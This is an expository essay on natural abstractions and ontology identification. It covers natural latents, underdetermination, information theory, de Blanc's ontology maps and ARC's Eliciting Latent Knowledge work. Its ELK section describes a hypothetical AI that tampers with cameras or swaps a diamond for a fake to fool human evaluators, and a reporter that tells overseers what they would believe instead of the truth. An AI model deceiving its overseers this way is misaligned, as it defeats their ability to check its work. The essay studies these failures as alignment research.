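# Natural abstractions and ontology identification: how far they can be formally defined

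## What would it mean to define an agent's concepts formally?

An agent's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to model the world. Ontology identification is the problem of finding, inside another agent's possibly changing model, what corresponds to a concept we specify in our own terms. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the world has compact summaries of what matters far away, and that many kinds of mind, including humans, come to use the same ones. If so, ontology identification might be solvable. Much of the formal work comes from John Wentworth and David Lorell, who write on the forum LessWrong. The motive is partly practical. The forum post *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives two applications, reading the internals of neural networks and getting an AI system to learn what people value. Both require a map from one mind's concepts to another's.

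The post opens with two agents, Alice and Bob, who see the same sequence of numbers and give the same odds on every bet. Alice thinks the numbers come from rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts them with a complicated neural network. Alice's model explains the numbers entirely through the die's bias, which she never observes. Does Bob's network also contain the concept of that bias? More generally, when can one agent's concept be expressed in the other's terms?

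### One bag, two coins

The terms can be defined precisely with an example small enough to compute by hand. A bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it twice. The two results, X1 and X2, are observables, variables that both agents predict, so their predictions can be compared. The coin's identity, Λ, is a latent variable, or latent. Alice never sees it but uses it to explain what she does see. Her generative model is the joint probability distribution P(X1, X2, Λ), which also describes how to generate data by drawing a coin and flipping it twice. Under this model, two heads have probability ½(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.41, two tails have the same probability, and each mixed result has probability 0.09.

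Bob does not think of coins as having biases. In his model, the first flip is fair and a hidden switch governs the second. With probability 0.64 the second flip copies the first; otherwise it is a fresh fair flip. The probability of two heads is then ½(0.64 + 0.18) = 0.41, as in Alice's model, and the other three outcomes match too, so no bet on the two flips can distinguish the models. But Bob's switch does not correspond to Alice's coin, because its setting alone gives no information about whether a flip will land heads or tails. The nearest thing Bob has to "which coin" is the first flip, which in Alice's model identifies the right coin only nine times in ten.

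A third flip might distinguish Alice's model from Bob's. After two heads, Alice gives another head a probability of 0.89, while a Bob who thinks each flip copies the last in the same way gives it 0.82. But more data doesn't always help. Suppose Alice thinks all biases from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and Bob thinks of an urn that starts with one ball marked H and one marked T. Each time he draws a ball, he puts it back along with another of the same kind. After k heads in n flips, both agents give heads a probability of (k+1)/(n+2), so they agree on every sequence, however long. Yet Alice's concept nearly translates into Bob's here, because after a thousand draws the share of H balls in the urn will usually be within about three percentage points of what Alice calls the bias. So some rival ontologies contain a close match for Alice's concept and some don't, and we can't tell which from their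 predictions.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from this kind of set-up. They require P(X = x) to be the same under both models for every x, a condition they call agreement on observables. The agents may disagree about anything outside X, but they must agree on how to split X into separate pieces X1 and X2, so they already share a small part of an ontology.

### Same observations, different theories

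Philosophers of science have long worried about this. The general form that matters here is due to Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*. He first considered swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physical theory. The new version contradicts the old one but predicts the same observations. Quine didn't count it as a real rival, since anyone can undo the swap. (Alice could rename her two coins to the same effect.) He then asked whether our total theory of the world must have rivals that no reinterpretation of its terms could reconcile with it, and left the question open.

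Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, has since proved the thesis for a large class of theories. If a consistent theory postulates infinitely many theoretical entities and a mechanical procedure could list its axioms, then it has a rival theory that fits the same observations. This holds for any combination of several precise definitions of "same observations" and "same theory". The proof covers theories in first-order logic whose predicates divide cleanly into empirical and theoretical, which real science only roughly resembles.

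Bob's latent might determine the value of Alice's without hers determining his, just as translation between logical theories can work in only one direction. Johannesson defines a translation as replacing each basic predicate of one theory with a formula of the other while leaving the logical structure unchanged. Quine counted two theories as the same if some translation turns one into the other. But if a theory's only axiom is "everything is P", translating P as "is identical to itself" makes the axiom trivial and turns the theory into one with no axioms. No translation turns the empty theory back into the original.

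The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* reviews arguments about how serious underdetermination is. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin point out that the boundary of the observable moves as instruments improve, so later observations may distinguish two theories that match today, as with the third flip. P. Kyle Stanford considers Newtonian physics with the whole universe at rest and the same physics with the universe drifting at constant speed. He replies that the drift plays no role in the physics and sensible physicists should drop it. John Earman offers cases that are harder to dismiss, such as Newtonian gravity as a force field and Newtonian gravity as curved spacetime. Most philosophers of science, according to the Encyclopedia, doubt that such cases are widespread. But a single case is enough to show that matching predictions can't *guarantee*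 matching concepts, so any guarantee has to come from extra conditions on the latents.

### Children learn words anyway

In practice, people seem to share concepts, and Wentworth and Lorell rely on this. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which carry very little information, so they must narrow down the possible meanings almost entirely before they hear the word.

A child who hears a new word applied to one object could take it to mean many things. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) gives the example of a child hearing "dog" applied to Max, a passing Dalmatian. The word could mean all dogs, all spotted things, the front half of a dog, or all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse. The paper also describes a 1978 study by Carey and Bartlett, in which an adult asked children for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". Many children worked out from one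 or two such requests that "chromium" meant the other tray's olive green, and about half still remembered this roughly five weeks later.

In an earlier conference paper under the same main title (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2005), 36 four-year-olds helped a puppet find all of his "feps" or "blicks" among 24 toys. When the experimenter had named just one toy, say a Dalmatian, children chose toys of the same narrow kind 85% of the time, toys from the wider everyday category (other dogs) 31% of the time, and toys from the broad class (other animals) 3% of the time. When she had named three near-identical toys, they chose toys from the everyday category only 13% of the time. The children treated three Dalmatians in a row as a suspicious coincidence if the word meant dogs in general. If "fep" could instead stand for any subset of the toys, with all subsets equally likely, three named toys would settle the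 status of those three and give no information about the others. The children could generalise only because they started with a short list of candidate meanings.

Simulations are consistent with this. In *Brain-constrained neural modeling explains fast mapping of words to meaning*, networks that already had the relevant concepts and sounds formed word-specific representations after 1 to 10 exposures, while networks without them needed 40 to 100. But word learning involves more than quick guessing. *Prior Exposure and Toddlers’ Sleep-Related Memory for Novel Words* notes that children's performance drops when researchers test their memory for word meanings guessed this way.

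The evidence supports a narrower claim than the natural abstraction hypothesis. Children and adults have the same kind of brain and live in much the same surroundings, so a shared list of candidates might reflect human biology as easily as the structure of the world. Wentworth and Lorell also cite similarities between neural networks and people, which would bear on which explanation is right. Still, a shared list is hard to reconcile with the idea that concepts are arbitrary.

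### Measuring what one variable tells about another

Saying that Bob's latent "contains" Alice's requires a measure of information. *Elements of Information Theory* (Cover and Thomas, 2006) and *CS5275 Lecture 8* (Scarlett, 2025) give in full the standard definitions used here.

An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so rarer events carry more. The entropy of a variable is the average over its possible values:

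H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.469 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits. A variable with four values, with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, has an entropy of 1.75 bits, which is also the smallest average number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine its value.

Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty left in Y once you know X. Before any flips, Alice has 1 bit of uncertainty about which coin came out of the bag. After one flip she has H(Λ|X1) = 0.469 bits, and after three she would have about 0.138. When H(Y|X) is zero, X determines Y completely, so Y is a function of X. We can therefore test whether Alice's concept is expressible in Bob's terms by computing the entropy left in her concept given his. We can also allow for near misses, where the leftover entropy is at most a small error ε (epsilon).

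Wentworth and Lorell work through a near miss. A third agent, Carol, flips a coin of unknown bias 1000 times, notes the median result (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and then flips it another 1000 times. The second batch reveals the median of the first almost perfectly, leaving only 0.058 bits of entropy. Nearly all of that comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so roughly 6% of the possible biases are too close to one half for the second batch to show which side won the first, and each of those leaves about one bit of uncertainty.

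Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty that one variable brings about in another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. In the bag example, one flip provides 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about the coin, and each flip provides 0.320 bits about the other.

The two flips no longer share those 0.320 bits once you know which coin it is. Given the 90% coin, the chance of two heads is 0.9 × 0.9, and the first flip doesn't help predict the second. This is conditional independence, and Wentworth and Lorell say that a latent mediates between observables when it makes them independent in this way. Alice's coin mediates between the flips, but Bob's switch doesn't, because on the "copy" setting the first flip determines the second. Given the switch, the flips share 0.64 bits, twice as much as before. Bob's urn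 does mediate between an earlier batch of draws and a later one, because the earlier draws affect the later ones only through the balls now in the urn. This difference is important in the natural latent theorems.

We can also write conditional independence as a Markov chain, X1 → Λ → X2, in which each variable depends on earlier ones only through the one immediately before it. The first flip can't provide more information about the second (0.320 bits) than about the coin (0.531 bits). This is an example of the data processing inequality, which holds for all Markov chains.

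The last tool is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which measures how badly a distribution Q stands in for the true distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q is the average number of extra bits needed to store data from P with a code designed for Q. It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order matters. Approximating a fair coin by one that lands heads a quarter of the time adds 0.2075 bits, while the reverse adds 0.1887. For latents, its main use is to measure how far a condition is from holding exactly. If we treat the two flips from the bag as independent, with probability 0.25 for each of the four results, the divergence of the true distribution from this approximation is 0.320 bits, which equals the mutual information calculated earlier. Wentworth and Lorell measure approximation error this way throughout, with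 ε as the number of bits by which a condition fails.

### Definition, existence, agreement, use

With these tools, a formal account of concepts could do four things: define a concept precisely enough that we can check whether a candidate variable qualifies, prove that something satisfies the definition, prove that if Alice and Bob each have a variable that satisfies it, the two variables match, and show that real minds use such variables. People easily confuse these, and the bag of coins example is enough to show that they are different.

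If we define an agent's concepts by mediation, concepts that meet the definition can exist without agents agreeing on them. Alice's coin meets it, but so does the first flip, trivially, because once X1 is known, it provides no further information about X2. If Alice thinks in terms of the coin and Bob thinks in terms of the first flip, both meet the definition, but their concepts differ because the flip leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the coin.

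A stricter definition can fail earlier. One such definition requires a variable that either flip alone reveals with certainty. This requirement is clear, but in the bag example only a constant satisfies it. All four results of the two flips are possible, so the value that goes with heads on one flip must also go with both heads and tails on the other, which leaves only one possible value.

Wentworth and Lorell prove agreement between agents for natural latents, given their conditions. Condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of how to split a model into many latents, also aims for agreement. *Condensation and Relevance* expresses the hope that agents who agree on something like the readings of scientific instruments would, under further assumptions, also share a set of abstract concepts. Neither result would show that any actual mind contains these latents. Wentworth and Lorell support that further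 claim with an intuition rather than a theorem. They suggest that a system that has to predict one part of the world from another through a narrow channel should tend to carry only the information needed for the prediction.

People can also use a concept successfully before any of the rest is settled. Four-year-olds and adults manage to mean the same thing by "dog", though nobody has a formal definition of a dog to check them against. Attempts to define concepts include direct mappings between models, information at a distance, redundancy, natural latents and condensation. Their records on these four counts are very different, and success on one count is no evidence of success on the next.

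## What is the ontology identification problem, and can the mapping be defined directly?

The most direct way to connect two ontologies is to write down a map from the states of one model to the states of the other. People first wanted such a map because a programmer may state a goal in the terms of one model, and the machine pursuing that goal may later switch to a different model.

### A goal about carbon

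Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from a wiki on AI alignment, illustrates the problem using an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power, the diamond maximizer, whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal is deliberately simple. Unlike happiness, the amount of diamond seems to have a precise definition, the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

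Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. In the agent's model, a carbon atom is a basic object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it bonds to. The goal is a few lines of code that count the type-6 objects bonded to four other type-6 objects. Later the agent learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Its new model contains no type-6 objects, so the code counts zero diamonds in every future the model describes. A person would redefine carbon as "a nucleus with six protons" and carry on. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding but offers no formula for it.

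More computing power doesn't help, as the theoretical agent AIXI shows. AIXI considers every computer program that could turn its actions into its sensory inputs, gives simpler programs more weight, and updates on what it observes. It can find a program that predicts its webcam feed very well, but the programmers know only what that program's inputs and outputs mean. The rest is arbitrary code, with no general rule for reading off the number of diamonds. The program might simulate a universe in which an advanced civilisation evolves and works out the next webcam frame, in which case any count of real diamonds would be somewhere in the thoughts of simulated people. The programmers also can't make pictures of diamonds the goal, because the agent could just hold pictures up to its webcam.

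They could instead allow only programs that simulate worlds made of classical atoms, so that the counting code always has something to count. In our universe this agent would run into experiments that classical atoms can't explain. Its simplest remaining hypothesis would be that a gigantic computer built from classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the webcam. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary world outside that computer.

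Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, turned this into a general research problem. Given a goal stated in one ontology and a model of the world, how can we find the goal's ontology in the model, and for which kinds of model is this possible?

New physics illustrates the problem clearly, but according to Arbital, the problem is likely to arise much earlier. A realistic agent would think about wings when designing aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it might switch to a more efficient representation of carbon at any time. A companion tutorial, *Ontology identification*, therefore distinguishes not knowing what diamonds ultimately consist of from not knowing where the agent's model represents them.

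Even a successful rebinding leaves choices open. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, and a definition of carbon written before anyone knew about neutrons doesn't determine whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, where the answer depends partly on what we value in people.

One commenter on the article thinks the diamond example is misleading because nobody would specify a real system's goals by hand-coding a list of atoms. The commenter also argues that an agent that had learned the meaning of "programmer" from experience could presumably apply the same learning process after its model of physics changed. The point about hand-coded goals seems right, but the learning process would still have to find the intended concept among all the others that fit the examples.

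### De Blanc's map between models

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc proposed a way to compute the map. He used finite-state models, in which the world is in one of finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action x, the state changes with probabilities that depend on the action and the current state, and the new state produces a sensor reading. A model with n states and s possible readings consists of an n × n matrix Tˣ of transition probabilities for each action x, and one s × n matrix A of reading probabilities. Each column holds the probabilities for one state. The old model, O₀, and the new model, O₁, have the same actions and sensors but may have different states.

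The map φ assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. It goes from new to old because the agent's utility function U is defined only on old states. The utility of a new state is then the expected value of U under the distribution φ assigns to it, and the resulting utility function is written U∘φ.

De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the models and not on the names of their states. If the models have identical structure, φ should match their states exactly, and if they are nearly identical it should come close. To achieve this he added a map ψ in the other direction. (He writes it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse.) With good maps, either model can stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, we can translate the current state into the old model, apply the old transition matrix and translate the result back, so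 ψT₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. The old model's sensor predictions should also survive translation, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. The same goes for using the new model in place of the old. He measured each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns, and chose φ and ψ to minimise the total:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

(The printed formula has an extra factor in each sensor term, which makes the matrix sizes clash. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

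His example is a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells, can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a hill-climbing search, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements. It stopped at several different local optima, and the best of ten runs gave these results:

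| New cell | Old cell assigned by φ | Utility carried over | Chance of returning to the same new cell after φ and then ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 71.5% |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 27.6% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 71.5% |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 100% |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as intuition suggests. De Blanc describes the round trips as close to the identity, meaning that they change almost nothing. That is fair for the end cells but not for the middle one. If the agent steps left from new cell 3, it actually moves to new cell 2. The map φ splits new cell 3 between old cells 2 and 3, a step left moves these to old cells 1 and 2, and ψ turns the result into a 51% chance of new cell 1, a 35% chance of new cell 2 and a 13% chance of new cell 3. The old model has too few cells for the round trip to be more accurate everywhere.

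The corridor is also an easy test, because the agent can see directly whether it has reached its goal. If the goal had been old cell 3, the same φ would give new cell 4 a utility of 1 and new cell 3 a utility of about 0.5. Old cell 3 is both third from the left and one step from the right end. In the long corridor, those descriptions refer to different cells, and φ assigns the higher utility to the one next to the right end. Nothing in either model indicates which description the programmer meant.

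De Blanc's method may fail completely for goals about things the agent can't observe. For example, an agent might want a coin in a sealed box to be heads up. It can turn the box over or leave it alone, and no sensor reading depends on which face is up. If the agent then gets a new model with exactly the same structure, matching heads with heads makes de Blanc's total zero, but so does matching heads with tails, because turning the box over swaps the two states under either labelling. If the search finds the swapped map, the agent will pursue tails. The tie is unavoidable because de Blanc requires that the names of states not matter.

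In the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter asked why de Blanc used Kullback–Leibler divergence, given that it isn't symmetric. Another thought it was too early to look for algorithms while so many philosophical questions were open. Colthurst (2013) argued that scientists rarely need to construct φ, because the evidence for a new theory usually suggests how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for instance, came with rules for combining velocities.

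Colthurst's main objection was to U∘φ. An agent might believe that there are ten positions in a line, with higher utility at each step, and then discover that there are really a hundred, ten inside each old one. If φ maps each new position to the old one that contains it, utility stays flat across each group of ten and then jumps, but a smooth rise seems closer to the original goal. φ gives probabilities, so the average could rise smoothly, as a reply pointed out. However, the quantity de Blanc minimises does not include U, so a low total is no evidence that the goal has been preserved. Colthurst concluded that designers must also supply meta-preferences, such as a preference for smooth or simple utility functions, but had no general way to construct them.

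De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it is too slow for large ontologies. He hoped to start a discussion of the problem. The paper is useful as a first proposal because it is precise enough for us to see exactly where it goes wrong.

### What if there is nothing to map to?

De Blanc's search always returns some map, whether or not the old states have real counterparts. In 2020, John Wentworth asked in *The Pointers Problem* what happens when they have none, with a human in the place of the agent whose model is out of date.

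Wentworth represents a person as an idealised agent who chooses actions to maximise expected utility, E[u(X)], where X stands for the variables in the person's model. Most of these variables are latents, such as trees, cars and the happiness of others, which people infer from light and sound. People care about the actual values of these latents, not just their own estimates. For example, someone whose friend vanished ten years ago may hope that the friend is living happily, even if no news ever comes.

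An AI system that learned only from people's estimates could therefore go badly wrong. Suppose it shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but none of the pictures show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If a few pictures of other worlds include news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds lower, the system may learn that people want genocides to stay out of the news.

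So the system should aim at the real values of the latents. But someone may want ghosts to be happy, and not just want to believe that they are, even though there are no ghosts for the system to help. Wentworth's problem is to determine which functions of which variables in the world or in another model, if any, correspond to the latents in a person's model, and to define what "correspond" means. An AI system that adopts the person's model will inherit its errors and predict badly. If it uses a better model, the latents that the person cares about may not be defined in it.

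Neither observing people's behaviour nor asking them to rank actions solves this. People's choices depend only on their estimates, so their behaviour can't reveal how much they value the happiness of strangers their choices will never affect. If the system described its possible actions and asked people to rank them, they would have to predict the consequences with their own models, and a premodern thinker's model might not include genetic engineering.

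Wentworth's problem is also wider than de Blanc's. De Blanc could read both models as matrices, but nobody can read a person's model directly, and people have only partial and unreliable access to their own.

### Translating the model or imitating the human

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines whether a machine could learn the map from examples instead. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system picks a sequence whose forecast looks good to humans. Some of those sequences might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't forecast the misleading video.

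Christiano and colleagues propose adding a reporter, a second trained component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" For simplicity, they assume that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilistic dependence. The two nets contain different variables, and the main difficulty is finding the correspondence between them. They reserve the term "ontology identification" for this simplified case.

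The desired reporter is a direct translator, which computes each human variable from the predictor's variables. The human's net might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack", while the predictor's net might record what is at every point in space. The direct translator goes through the points until it finds the diamond, checks which description fits and answers accordingly.

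But training might instead produce a human simulator. This reporter takes only the action sequence and the video from the predictor, then works out what a human who saw them would believe. If a fake diamond looks convincing on camera, the reporter answers that the diamond is safe. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's later call for solutions, describes both reporters as maps between the same two nets. Both get the observations right but fill in the latent variables differently.

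The training data come from cases simple enough for humans to label confidently. In those cases, what a human would believe is true, so the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers. If the human labellers make a mistake, the human simulator has lower training error because it reproduces the mistake.

Christiano and colleagues looked for data on which the two reporters would disagree. A human could operate the vault, try to fool another human, and then label the result using inside knowledge. This penalises a reporter that imitates the fooled observer, but not one that reasons as well as possible within human concepts. AI assistants could help people understand more of the world, but the predictor may still have learned things that human science would need far more computation to discover. People could even adopt the most predictive Bayes net available, but if it had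 no variable for "diamond", they would again have to interpret an unfamiliar model.

They also tried to favour the translator without new data. One idea is to penalise complicated reporters, since the human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. But that model has a fixed size, while the translator may have to grow with the predictor, so the human simulator is simpler when the predictor is large enough. Another idea is to penalise slow reporters, since the translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached. Christiano and colleagues thought this was more promising and couldn't rule out that some clever dataset would make it work. A third idea is to penalise reporters that rely on the finished video forecast. This fails if a competent robber disables the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond, because the predictor can then compute what humans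 will believe before it computes what is true.

ARC later invited outside proposals. One family of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, as a translator's should. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers to pick, more or less arbitrarily, one of the situations a human would consider consistent with the video. Its answers would vary a great deal without revealing anything about the diamond.

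These counterexamples show only that each method could fail. ARC chose to rule out any strategy with a single plausible failure because methods that work on today's systems might stop working on far more capable ones. Ordinary training might well produce the translator, and Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious which reporter it would find. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from this distinction between reporters and also reviews experiments in which researchers recovered information related to truth from the internal activity of language models. These experiments suggest that models often contain knowledge that their outputs don't reliably express, but they don't establish that a reporter trained on easy questions will translate that knowledge when humans can no longer check the answers.

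### How far can a few examples extend a concept?

The forum post *Implications of automated ontology identification* tries to show that no algorithm could find a trustworthy reporter from easy examples alone. It assumes that humans label a set of easy cases without error, and that an algorithm takes these labels and a suitable predictor and returns a reporter. The reporter is guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no", and to answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

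Any such "yes" must be correct, so we can add the case to the easy set and run the algorithm again with a new predictor. If we can always find a suitable predictor, the process continues until it answers every case correctly. A finite set of narrow examples would then determine what a concept means in situations that nobody had imagined.

The post calls this absurd, because how a concept extends to new cases can depend on what people value. Surgery that turned a dog into its exact mirror image would leave every organ looking normal, but the dog would starve because its molecules would have the wrong handedness to digest any food on Earth. Someone who had never heard of molecular handedness might call the dog healthy. A mirror-image diamond, however, is as good as the original. To treat the two cases differently, an algorithm would need information about what people want from dogs and diamonds,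 but the examples contained only plain factual questions. The post doesn't prove that such an algorithm is impossible, and one of its writers calls the argument an attempted reductio in the comments.

The most direct objection in the comments is to the assumption that every case has a true answer, which the post calls a true decision boundary. The commenter argues that this assumes our intuitions about diamonds have already been extended to every possible case, and that extending them is the whole problem. If a machine takes a diamond apart molecule by molecule and puts it back together, there may be no fact about whether it is the same diamond. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" in such cases, and a planner could choose only plans where the answer is a clear yes. Then the concept doesn't have to cover every case, and the strange conclusion doesn't follow.

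The commenter was responding to the post's writer, who had asked how there could be any safety guarantee without a true answer. But under the objection, only the unclear cases lack a true answer, so a guarantee could still cover the clear ones. The mirror-image dog is harder to set aside because the labellers wouldn't realise that the case was unclear, so the reporter would have to detect a gap in their concept that they had missed.

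Repeating the extension may never reach the hard cases. One commenter gives the example of deciding whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology, where the easy cases are short, simple essays. If an essay is slightly too long, a reporter can delete one blank space from the end and classify the rest. Each round correctly adds new cases, but the process can continue forever without reaching a long essay that has no spaces to delete. Other commenters note that repetition can't create information that the original labels lacked. In the argument, each new "yes" counts as certain, but if each were only 99% reliable, the chance that a hundred independent ones were all correct would be about 37%. The post's writer accepts that no procedure can beat the best possible inference from the original labels, and says that the open question is how far that inference extends.

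Another comment reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. If two possible worlds agree on every easy label but differ on some harder case, a reporter that must never be wrong has to refuse that case. The writer replies that, by this reasoning, no program could learn to tell cats from dogs, since any set of labelled pictures also fits some other distinction. People do learn one another's concepts from a few examples, though the four-year-olds who learned "fep" had a short list of candidate meanings to help them.

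Neither de Blanc's search nor ARC's reporter has such a list. De Blanc's formula scores how well whole models match, but doesn't indicate which of their states *should* have counterparts. ARC's two reporters fit the same labels, and the penalties for size and slowness favour a translation only when it happens to be small or fast. Both approaches lack an account of which concepts two models of the same world should be expected to share. Wentworth hints at one with the example of trees. Even an alien with a radically different model could notice that examining one tree provides information about others.

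## Can a concept be defined as the information that matters far away?

John Wentworth looked for structure in the world that any good model would have to reflect, rather than comparing two models state by state. Most details of an object make no difference to anything far from it. The few that do are useful to anyone making predictions from a distance, so different minds might all form concepts that summarise them.

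### The hypothesis in three parts

In an April 2021 forum post, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth split the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, all the information relevant far away fits in a summary with many fewer dimensions (separate numbers) than the system itself. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence, which later writers call universality, is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

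Wentworth regarded abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. For convergence he hoped to prove theorems, though he wasn't yet sure what they should state.

The post supports abstractability with examples. A gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but we need only one number, its angle of rotation, to predict the rest of the gearbox. Early scientists studying a sled on a slope could have considered billions of variables, including the phase of the moon, but they could get repeatable speeds by controlling about a dozen. Wentworth adds in the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that something like this must be true fairly often for science to work as it does. This is fair evidence, although scientists make most progress on systems that have such summaries.

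The human-compatibility claim is more doubtful as stated. A commenter on the September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that if everyday concepts already matched these summaries, science would take little effort. Energy, the standard example of such a summary, became a precise concept only in the nineteenth century. The commenter suggests claiming only that some of the summaries are human-compatible, which avoids the problem.

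### A gas in a box

Wentworth's main example of how details become irrelevant is a gas, which he models as balls bouncing around a sealed box without losing energy. A complete description gives the position and velocity of every ball, using six numbers per ball. Describing the molecules in a litre of air this way would take more than 10²³ numbers.

Nobody can measure these numbers exactly, and collisions magnify the errors, a kind of sensitivity called chaos. A ball slightly off course hits the next ball at a slightly different point and bounces off at a noticeably different angle. If the error doubled with each collision, a measurement accurate to one part in a billion would be useless after about thirty collisions.

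The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same throughout. Collisions don't magnify an error in an observer's estimate of the energy, so today's estimate will be just as good tomorrow. The three numbers also determine the familiar properties of the gas. Its density is the number of balls divided by the volume, its temperature depends on the energy per ball, and its pressure is two-thirds of the energy divided by the volume. Chaos makes everything else in the original description irrelevant to long-range predictions.

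A later post, *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator*, concludes that even a superintelligence would track the same conserved quantities as a human physicist and make the same predictions about the gas, because its instruments would also have limited precision.

The post also explains that the balls' motion preserves the rest of the information but mixes it into ever finer digits of their positions and velocities. If someone flips two coins in secret and reveals only that they match, we learn one bit about the pair and nothing about either coin. Similarly, an early measurement of the gas still gives information about the coarse and fine digits together, but almost none about the coarse digits alone.

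A few unknown digits are enough to cause this. Suppose someone constructs a function from a million input bits to one output bit by flipping a coin to choose the output for each possible input. A person who knows all but 50 of the input bits has, on average, less than a quadrillionth of a bit of information about the output, because almost exactly half of the 2⁵⁰ remaining possible inputs give an output of 1. Nearly all functions with many inputs behave like this. Quantities such as energy, which we can predict from rough measurements, are rare exceptions.

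### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth wanted a general way to calculate information at a distance, meaning the information that the state of one part of the world gives about parts far away in space or time. Calculating it directly is infeasible because it takes a table whose size grows exponentially with the number of parts. In his example of a chair, we might want to know how small patches of wood in one part depend on patches in another. If each patch has two possible states, the table for 300 patches would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

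He found a partial shortcut in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. The wording usually gets scrambled, but the message's length may survive because each player passes it on fairly reliably.

Wentworth models the physical world in the same way. The heat of a toaster reaches a distant thermometer only through the layers of air in between. Each layer is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates one part of the world from the rest. Once we know the state of the layer, the toaster provides no further information about anything beyond it. If M₀ is the toaster and M₁, M₂ and so on are successive layers, they form a Markov chain:

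M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …

The layers can also be moments in time, such as successive snapshots of the gas.

Someone who sees only layer n can work out a probability for each possible state of M₀. These probabilities form the posterior distribution P(M₀|Mₙ), which is the theorem's summary of the layer, fₙ(Mₙ). The posterior retains all the layer's information about M₀, so we can discard the rest of the layer without predicting M₀ any worse. According to the theorem, the posteriors also converge as n grows.

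Wentworth sketched the argument, and Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed review of his work, gave the first full formal version. It has five steps:

1. By the data processing inequality, no layer can contain more information about M₀ than the layer before it. So I(M₀;Mₙ) never rises as n grows.
2. Mutual information can't be negative. If it starts out finite and never rises, it must approach some limit.
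3. Far enough along the chain, there is therefore almost nothing left to lose. For any small ε, there is a layer beyond which I(M₀;Mₙ) − I(M₀;Mₙ₊ₖ) is less than ε for every k.
4. This difference equals I(M₀;Mₙ|Mₙ₊ₖ), the extra information about M₀ that someone who knows the later layer would gain from the earlier one. So the earlier layer adds less than ε bits.
5. Someone who knows both layers has the posterior P(M₀|Mₙ), because the later layer adds nothing to the earlier one. By step 4, that posterior must also be close to P(M₀|Mₙ₊ₖ). The posteriors from the two layers are therefore close to each other, and their average Kullback–Leibler divergence is exactly the information lost between them.

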